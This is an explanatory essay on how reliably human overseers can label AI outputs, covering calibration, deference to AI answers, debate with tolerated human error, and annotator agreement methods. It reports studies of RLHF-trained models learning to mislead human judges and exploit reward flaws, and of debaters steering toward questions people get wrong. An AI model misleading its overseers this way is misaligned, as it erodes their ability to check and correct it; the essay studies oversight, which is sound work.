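Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined patients' tongues with unwashed hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Overseers who learned whether their labels matched other overseers' labels, but never whether the labels were correct, could similarly become more confident in a shared mistake.

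Weather forecasters work under conditions that favor good calibration. They make the same kind of prediction every day, state it as a probability and soon see whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that for more than 16,800 American forecasts of rain in the period immediately ahead, made in 1967 and 1968, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was only three percentage points. The forecasters also used the whole probability scale, so their forecasts were more informative than giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, which would also be calibrated.

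In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions, each of which he had given one of three levels of confidence. The "almost certain" predictions were right 98.5% of the time, the "normal probability" ones 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Someone who needed very reliable predictions could have kept only the first group.

In several earlier studies, forecasters did less well, giving probabilities of rain that were too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Overseers may also overstate or understate their confidence if a wrong approval has worse consequences for them than a wrong rejection, or if they earn nothing for the cases they skip.

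Professionals can also be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts may judge a company's commercial prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Feedback on the tasks they are good at makes professionals confident, and they may carry that confidence over to tasks where they have no skill. Kahneman and Klein note that neither the professionals nor outside observers can easily tell the two kinds of task apart.

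Klein emphasizes engineers and forecasters, who usually decline to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they face clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Kahneman emphasizes psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term judgments and are more prone to overconfidence. A software engineer who reviews AI-written code may belong in either group. Crashes and failed tests give quick feedback on whether a program works, but a security flaw may stay hidden for years.

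People scored much lower outside their own field on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. The researchers had set out to collect questions that outsiders could not answer even with a search engine, so the gap does not describe science questions in general.

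The non-experts' accuracy alone can't show whether they knew the answers to a small easy subset, or whether they could have picked out which of their answers were right. They would get 34% right if they knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest. They would also get 34% if they had a slight edge over guessing on every question, or if they knew more than 12% of the answers and were misled on some of the other questions.

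The experts' score rises to 74% if we exclude clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect. Experts therefore sometimes submit answers without noticing a mistake that they can understand once someone points it out. This fits Christiano's argument that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

### Which easy cases confidence can find

Confidence can identify easy cases if misleading cases are rare among those people feel sure of. Suppose overseers are right on 95% of easy cases and 5% of misleading ones, and are equally confident about both. To keep accuracy on their confident answers at 90%, no more than about one in 18 of those answers can come from misleading cases. If one in four does, accuracy falls to 72.5%. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because it would remove easy and misleading cases at the same rate.

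Relying on overseers' confidence is most likely to work where they have made many similar judgments and soon learned whether they were right. Examples include judging whether a short program will pass its tests, whether a step in a school mathematics solution is correct, and what will happen in the next few days or weeks in a fairly regular environment. Such work gives people a chance to learn which cues mislead them. They can also often settle a doubtful case by checking it, so developers have less need to rely on their confidence.

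Overseers' confidence is much less trustworthy when they forecast decades ahead, judge whether an AI system has hidden goals, or choose between research directions. They rarely learn whether they were right about these, and people in the same field tend to share assumptions. Individual cases may still be easy, such as a forecast that contradicts itself, but in such cases the overseer can point to the contradiction instead of relying on a feeling of certainty.

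Between these extremes, developers would have to measure how often overseers' confident labels are right, which they could do by giving overseers cases from the same task with known answers. If the true figure is near 95%, about 120 confident labels would be enough to estimate it to within four percentage points. The test cases should include unusual ones, since a sample of routine work might contain no misleading items. Developers would also have to repeat the test as the AI system changed, because a new model may make mistakes that overseers have not yet learned to recognize, and seeing its answer first can alter how confident they feel.

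## How an AI's answer affects people's sense of what they can judge

In most of Koriat's experiments, people answered questions on their own and then said how sure they were. Overseers, by contrast, usually see an AI's response before they judge it, and they may know that the AI is right more often than they are. Their confidence then reflects both what they know about the question and how much they trust the AI.

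A label based on trust alone cannot help anyone find the AI's mistakes, even though it may well be correct. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and an overseer agrees with everything it produces. The overseer's labels are then 75% accurate, which looks far better than chance. But the overseer accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, so J, the measure Rad and colleagues use to describe graders, is zero. In their model, training on these labels would leave the AI's accuracy unchanged.

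### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues found that people with an unreliable assistant outscored both the assistant and their own unaided results, and credited tactics such as cross-examining the assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the exam results, that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise went along with the assistant.

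On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider gap, 3.6 messages versus 5.8, in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. The number of messages made no difference on the questions about a long story, which participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge.

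This evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be correlated with wrong answers even if cross-examination helped.

If people did use this strategy, that supports one part of the case for an easy subset, because the strategy works only if people can tell which answers they know. But it adds less as models improve. Suppose people know the answers to 40% of the questions and defer to the model on the rest, and the model is right 65% of the time on both kinds. Together they get 40% + 60% × 65% = 79%, 14 points better than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they get 97%, a gain of only two points, because the strategy can correct the model's mistakes only on questions that people know. And if people are right on only 90% of the answers they think they know, the total drops to 93%, two points below the model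 alone.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. As the longer version describes, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Alone, they got 55% right overall and 60% right on the questions where they said they were doing more than "just guessing". So they had some sense of which answers they knew, but it would have been a weak way to pick out the correct ones.

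After the conversations, participants got 71% of the questions right, while the assistant alone got 75%. Each person's four questions included one that the assistant had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got that question right in 72 of 192 cases (38%), which implies that they got about 82% of the others right. They accepted roughly 82% of the assistant's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, was about 0.2. A label with random, symmetric errors would have the same J if it were right 60% of the time.

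In 40 of the 72 successes, participants drew contradictory statements out of the assistant, worked out the right answer from its various replies, or both. In another 20, the assistant gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions is a skill that can help people catch a model's mistakes, but it would not work if the model's wrong answers were consistent with one another.

Half of the participants also read the assistant's arguments for both options before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions where the assistant's original answer was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

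### Confidence after twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time" (the actual figure was 75%).

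Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to test its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. When legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the lists for the problems that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, they thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

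Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. But from their first estimate to their last, the odds they gave the answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

Defenders of the easy subset can point to that difference, because it means that confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones after people had seen the AI's answer. Critics can point out that confidence also rose on wrong answers, which makes a fixed confidence threshold unreliable. Suppose an overseer is 75% sure of every answer after reading it, and then does research that doubles their odds on wrong answers and quadruples their odds on right ones. They would then be 86% sure of the wrong answers and 92% sure of the right ones. A 90% threshold would separate the two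 groups perfectly, but an 80% threshold, which would have excluded every answer before the research, would now accept them all. Real estimates also vary from case to case, so the overseer would be more confident in many wrong answers than in many right ones.

Participants' written explanations suggest why their confidence rose. Many took the lack of any contradiction as support for the AI. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

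That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer and finds no contradiction should become 81% sure, even if the answer is wrong. But someone who finds a contradiction should drop to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, so participants seem to have treated unsuccessful searches as stronger evidence than they were. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

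Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but these participants also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so these results only hint that seeing the AI's answer makes good researchers less accurate. If it does, developers could ask overseers to research a case and commit to a judgment before they see the response. That is possible for a question with two answers, but often not for a long program or research paper, because overseers have nothing to judge until they see the response.

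Other overseers might do better, since the participants were mostly laypeople working on specialist subjects. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results are weak evidence about stronger methods, such as debate with several rounds. Participants had to give a probability for every question, so the experiment did not test whether they would have skipped the right questions if allowed to.

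### Knowing how good one is, with and without AI

People who know their own level of skill should be better at deciding when to follow an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. About two-thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told them the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

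The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had the AI's help would have done better by copying its estimates every time. When working alone, four in five participants were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points.

Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy on photographs without AI help. Among people of equal skill, the better calibrated gained more from the AI. Improving calibration by one standard deviation added 1.4 points to the gain, about a fifth of the average gain. People who had little skill and knew it gained the most, nearly ten points. Less confident people lost more when the AI was wrong, presumably because they followed it too readily, while more confident people lost more when it was right.

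People who are calibrated in this sense can tell whether to trust themselves or the AI in general, but they need discrimination to tell which photographs they have judged correctly. The experiment also rewarded accuracy, and since the AI outperformed about 94% of the participants working alone, most people could become more accurate by deferring to it. Overseers who learned to defer in the same way would give more accurate labels but catch fewer of the AI's errors. Training people to recognize the few cases where they know better than the AI would be more useful for oversight.

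People who use an AI to solve problems also misjudge how well they did. For *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for a large earlier sample without AI, but thought they had solved 16.5.

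Participants overestimated their scores in large part because they overestimated the AI. They thought ChatGPT would have solved about 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it solved 13.7. In written comments, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, so choosing overseers who understand the technology may not solve the problem.

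A second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues complicates the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. They offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately, and gave about half of them access to ChatGPT.

| Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used ChatGPT and people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. Using ChatGPT raised both the scores and the estimates.

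The first experiment also measured confidence on each problem, which matters more for finding an easy subset. Participants' confidence averaged 82 on a 0-to-100 scale when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Their discrimination score averaged 0.62, and 36 of the 246 participants scored no better than chance. Koriat's participants had scored about the same on ordinary questions. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but people using an AI seem to have judged their own answers about as poorly as people often do without one.

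ChatGPT changed how self-assessment varied with skill. The earlier sample without AI showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern even after the researchers had allowed for statistical artefacts, but with ChatGPT the pattern disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses these experiments, suggests this happened because a beginner with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, since part of the skill behind it belongs to the system. Developers who want skilled overseers should therefore test them without the AI.

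### When the AI's work is selected for approval

The AI answers discussed so far were whatever the model produced. Training and repeated sampling favour answers that people approve of, which can make approval less reliable even if people judge as well as before.

Suppose a judge approves every correct draft and 5% of incorrect ones. The table shows what the judge approves out of 10,000 drafts. In the last row, the model has learned to write incorrect drafts that the judge approves half the time.

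| Drafts that are correct | Incorrect drafts that pass | Correct drafts approved | Incorrect drafts approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 20% | 5% | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 100 | 4,950 | 2% |

In the first three rows, the judge is equally skilled and may feel equally sure of each approval. Only the rate at which the model produces correct drafts changes. On an easy task, nearly all approved drafts are correct, but when the model can hardly do the task, most approved drafts contain mistakes of the kind this judge misses. A user who asks for new drafts until one seems right will have the same problem.

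Developers who find that an overseer's confident approvals are 99% correct on tasks the model usually gets right therefore cannot assume the same on tasks it usually gets wrong. The test cases need a share of correct drafts similar to that of the tasks the overseer will judge, but on a hard task nobody may know that share. A second judge would help only if the two made different mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would both approve only 0.25% of incorrect drafts, and in the third row 80% of the drafts that passed would be correct. If both missed the same mistakes, 17% would be correct, as with one judge.

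The last row describes a further danger, that training makes a model's mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training, with a limit of three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

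Training the models raised people's approval of their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With one of the two reward models for the reading questions, people approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate on that task reached 58.5%, worse than guessing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tried, even when it was wrong.

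People also seemed more confident in their mistakes. On the reading questions, they more often said they were 100% confident that a wrong answer was right. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in incorrect programs they approved with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because their payment scheme for the programming task discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

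A later check casts doubt on what caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and made it easy for the models to exploit flaws in the reward. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does, but they still show that people can be much worse at judging one model's wrong answers than another's.

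Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But OpenAI's experiment with checkable mathematics solutions showed that training doesn't have to make a model's work harder to judge.

### Human errors in unknown places

UK AISI's proposal for tolerating human errors without knowing where they occur is based on a model that Geoffrey Irving set out in 2025. The model treats people as an *oracle*, a source that answers any question, though sometimes wrongly or inconsistently. It assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

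Irving builds the assumption into debate. An AI agent called Alice argues that a statement is true, and another called Bob tries to refute it. They break their arguments down into small questions that people answer. Bob can also mark up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. When Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold despite errors on any set of questions that size.

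For this to work, everyone in the debate has to be able to use Bob's markings. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff is asked whether to reject each question and is reset every time, so that his answers stay consistent. He is also tested on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff must have worked out a good deal in advance, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

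The size of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters will ask a different mix. Suppose people are wrong on 10,000 of a million possible questions. If debaters learn that some of those 10,000 help them win, half of the questions they ask might come from that group. People would then be wrong about half the time, even though their judgment, like that of the judge in the approval example, has not changed. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask but may not know the natural distribution. Whichever distribution they use, developers still have to assume that people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the questions.

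One objection to the model is that it may protect against too much. Whether an AI system is safe might depend on people's answers to 50 of the million questions. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the safety question, he can rewrite all 50 answers with a tiny part of the 1% he is allowed. Alice would then lose even if she were right. A commenter raised a similar problem using questions about whether computer programs eventually stop, where only a tiny share of the answers bear on any one program.

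The model also suits tasks on which people are usually right. On a task where human supervisors perform near chance, the error rate ε might be close to one half, and few arguments could survive that many errors. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that human judgment is systematically flawed on much of alignment research, the model may be least useful for that work, which is where developers need it most.

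Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with extra time, and then use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judgments are wrong. Developers would also need to know which distribution of questions to sample from, which he said is hard. The estimate would miss any mistakes that the experts shared with everyone else.

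Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much human error the procedure can allow for while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

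## Agreement among annotators as a sign of a correct label

Developers who can't tell which human judgments are wrong often give the same case to several annotators (people who label data). If the annotators agree, developers treat the label as probably right and the case as easy. This method is attractive because it needs no answer key.

Agreement suggests that a label is correct because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If eight out of ten people add a long column of figures and get 48,317, that is almost certainly the total, because random slips would have produced different numbers. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no labels, since any two people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. It fails for problems like the bat and the ball, where many people make the same mistake and answer 10 cents.

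### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often report *inter-annotator agreement*, the degree to which people who independently label the same cases give the same label. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, but it can be high by chance. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of programs at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960 that corrects for this:

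κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 programs.

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 45 | 5 |
| A rejects | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 80 programs. A approves half of the programs and B approves 60%, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative below that.

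The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose both reviewers approve the same 90 of the 100 programs, and each rejects five that the other approves. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05, because they never reject the same program.

Kappa shows whether annotators apply the same standard, but not whether the standard is right. Two reviewers who approve exactly the programs that pass a quick demonstration will have a kappa of 1, even if many of those programs fail under rare conditions.

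*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a web page to different visitors and measure which does better. Specialists and AI models agreed with one another when they predicted the winners, but their predictions were unrelated to which version won. The paper suggests that they shared a folk theory of what should work. In an earlier survey, more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won it, and the average score was 2.3, about what guessing would give.

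### What unanimous votes are worth

Suppose each annotator has a 74% chance of being right on every yes-or-no case, and their errors are independent. Three annotators will then all be right on 40.5% of cases (0.74³) and all be wrong on 1.8% (0.26³), so their unanimous answers will be right 96% of the time.

Now suppose that one case in ten is misleading, and that annotators are right 20% of the time on those cases and 80% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 74%, but their unanimous labels are less reliable.

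| Annotators | No misleading cases: unanimous on | No misleading cases: right when unanimous | One in ten misleading: unanimous on | One in ten misleading: right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% of cases | 96% | 52% of cases | 89% |
| 5 | 22% | 99.5% | 33% | just under 90% |
| 9 | 7% | 99.99% | 13% | just under 90% |

When the set includes misleading cases, unanimous labels are never more than 90% accurate, however many annotators the developer adds. People agree on the wrong answer to a misleading case as readily as on the right answer to an ordinary one, so one in ten unanimous cases is still misleading. Each extra annotator also reduces the number of cases with a unanimous label.

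A developer cannot detect the problem from the votes alone. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, these annotators produce the same pattern of votes as a group that is right 80% of the time on every case, and kappa is 0.36 for both groups. But when three annotators agree, their label is right 98% of the time in the group without misleading cases and 89% of the time in the other. To tell the groups apart, a developer needs cases with known answers. A hundred cases with unanimous votes would usually be enough, since about 11 of the labels would be wrong in one group and one or two in the other.

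*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) ran a similar test on AI models instead of people. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human labels. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. If they had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

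Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the nine were worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. In the worked example with misleading cases, the correlation is 0.17, but an unlimited number of annotators would still be equivalent to only about six independent ones.

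People may be more independent than AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on these tasks. But the human majority defined the right answer, so any mistake most people shared counted as correct. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about misleading items.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, compared with about 66% for five smaller ones. But the correlation between errors was 0.56 for the leading models and 0.20 for the smaller ones. The leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. One possible explanation is that more accurate judges avoid random mistakes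 but are still misled by deceptive cases, though the experiment does not identify the cause.

Adding the five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models alone was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed panel (91.5%). A developer who adds less accurate annotators for their independence can therefore end up with less accurate labels.

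### Inferring the truth from the votes

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. More elaborate methods estimate the labels and each annotator's reliability at the same time. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the best known of these, which Dawid and Skene developed in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers.

A computer can fit the Dawid–Skene model by starting from provisional labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each annotator says "yes" when the provisional label is "yes" and when it is "no". It then uses those rates to recalculate the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, one who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight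 of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% annotator can outvote five 60% annotators.

The original model ignores differences in difficulty. As *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out, it implicitly assumes that an annotator does equally well on all cases with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this with a model called GLAD, which estimates difficulty too:

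P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's expertise, and β is larger for easier cases. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1. The model resembles the Rasch model from exam design but needs no answer key.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether each smile showed real enjoyment, which depends on a muscle around the eyes. The majority vote matched the answers of two certified experts on 72% of the photographs, and GLAD matched them on 78%.

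Both models assume that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed (and, for GLAD, the difficulty). *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes the assumption for M annotators as a product:

P(all votes | truth) = P(vote 1 | truth) × … × P(vote M | truth)

Misleading cases violate this assumption. In the worked example, the Dawid–Skene model would estimate everyone's accuracy at 80% and give any label with three unanimous votes a 98% chance of being correct. GLAD would not help, because it assumes that a competent annotator's accuracy falls towards 50% as a case gets harder, but never below it. GLAD can represent people who are more likely to be wrong than right on every case, but not competent people who are misled by particular cases.

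Kohli's experiment shows that such methods gain little when judges share their errors. On the 1,000 sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and the majority vote 72.0%. On a different reasoning task, Dawid–Skene was 0.8 points better than the majority vote. Weighting each model's vote by its measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, hardly helped either.

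Some correct labels from outside the group could make the estimates more reliable. GLAD lets developers hold known labels fixed, which can improve its estimates for the remaining cases. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that keeps open two explanations for agreement, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments arrive.

### Recovering the truth from a wrong majority

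People who know the answer to a misleading question often also know that most others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, higher than the actual majority who say it. This makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular, because more people choose it than predicted.

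Prelec and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find the truth from votes and confidence alone. They compare idealized versions of two questions, in which everyone reasons perfectly from limited evidence.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
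| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical, but the correct answers are opposite. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than the majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split of votes.

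The artwork judgments show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a piece worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge again for every person. Under the surprisingly popular method, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

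Results have been weaker for predictions of future events. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in three preregistered experiments. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
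| American football, students who did best on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, participants who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, participants who did best on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly fans recruited online | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better than the majority among people with tested knowledge, and clearly worse among those who only claimed expertise. The gains amount to a few games or elections, so they could easily be due to chance.

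State capitals suit the method unusually well, because someone who knows a capital usually also knows which city others will name. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) used statements that the largest city in each US state is its capital, which is true of only 17 states. The majority was wrong on 24 of the 50 statements. A related rule, which picks the answer whose supporters better predicted the group's average estimate, was wrong on two.

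The method can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues promise only the best answer given the available evidence, which may be misleading. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, add that the guarantee covers questions with more than two possible answers only under stronger assumptions. Their own method handles more answers, but it requires most people's information to be nearly independent, which would not hold if everyone relied on the same few news sources. The approach also does not seem to transfer easily to AI judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found it no better than a majority vote for combining the answers of language models.

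For overseers, the method is most promising when a few people see something that others miss. A reviewer who finds a back door in a program will probably expect most colleagues to overlook it, and that prediction could help the method recover the correct label when the majority is wrong. But there may be no informed minority when the question is whether an AI system has hidden goals.

### Errors in labels that people agreed on

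Widely used datasets give some idea of how many errors survive agreement and review. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten such datasets. The figure was at least 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that crowdworkers had labelled by voting. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and other crowdworkers checked them, so the estimates would not include mistakes that most crowdworkers make.

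Expert review does not guarantee correct labels either. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organizers may have contributed to this by keeping only questions on which leading models disagreed with the official answer, since a model that answers correctly will disagree with an official answer that is wrong. Filtering for difficulty can therefore raise the share of wrong labels, just as asking for new drafts until one seems right can raise the share of accepted drafts that the judge got wrong.

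When most annotators disagree with the original label, it is sometimes unclear which label is wrong. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people relabel part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the majority changed about 3% of the original labels. But the original label records the digit the writer meant to write. If someone means to write a 7 and most readers see a 1, the majority label correctly describes how the digit looks, even though the writer intended a 7.

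### Whether to discard cases on which people disagree

Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman argued in 2009 for building test sets from the cases annotators agree on and estimating how many of those labels are still wrong. They pointed out that high agreement across a whole dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for part of it to be highly reliable. In their model, annotators label easy cases correctly and in effect toss coins on hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, two annotators will agree on 90% of all cases, and about 5.6% of the agreed labels will be wrong. With five annotators, the error rate among unanimous labels falls below 1%.

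This is close to the proposal for an easy subset, and if its assumptions hold, it works even when overseers are near chance overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, overseers are right 95% of the time on 100 easy cases and 50.6% of the time on the rest. If nine overseers label every case and their errors are independent, they will be unanimous on about 67 cases, and about 98% of those labels will be right. The developer would find most of the easy subset without asking overseers how confident they were, but would need 9,000 labels to do it.

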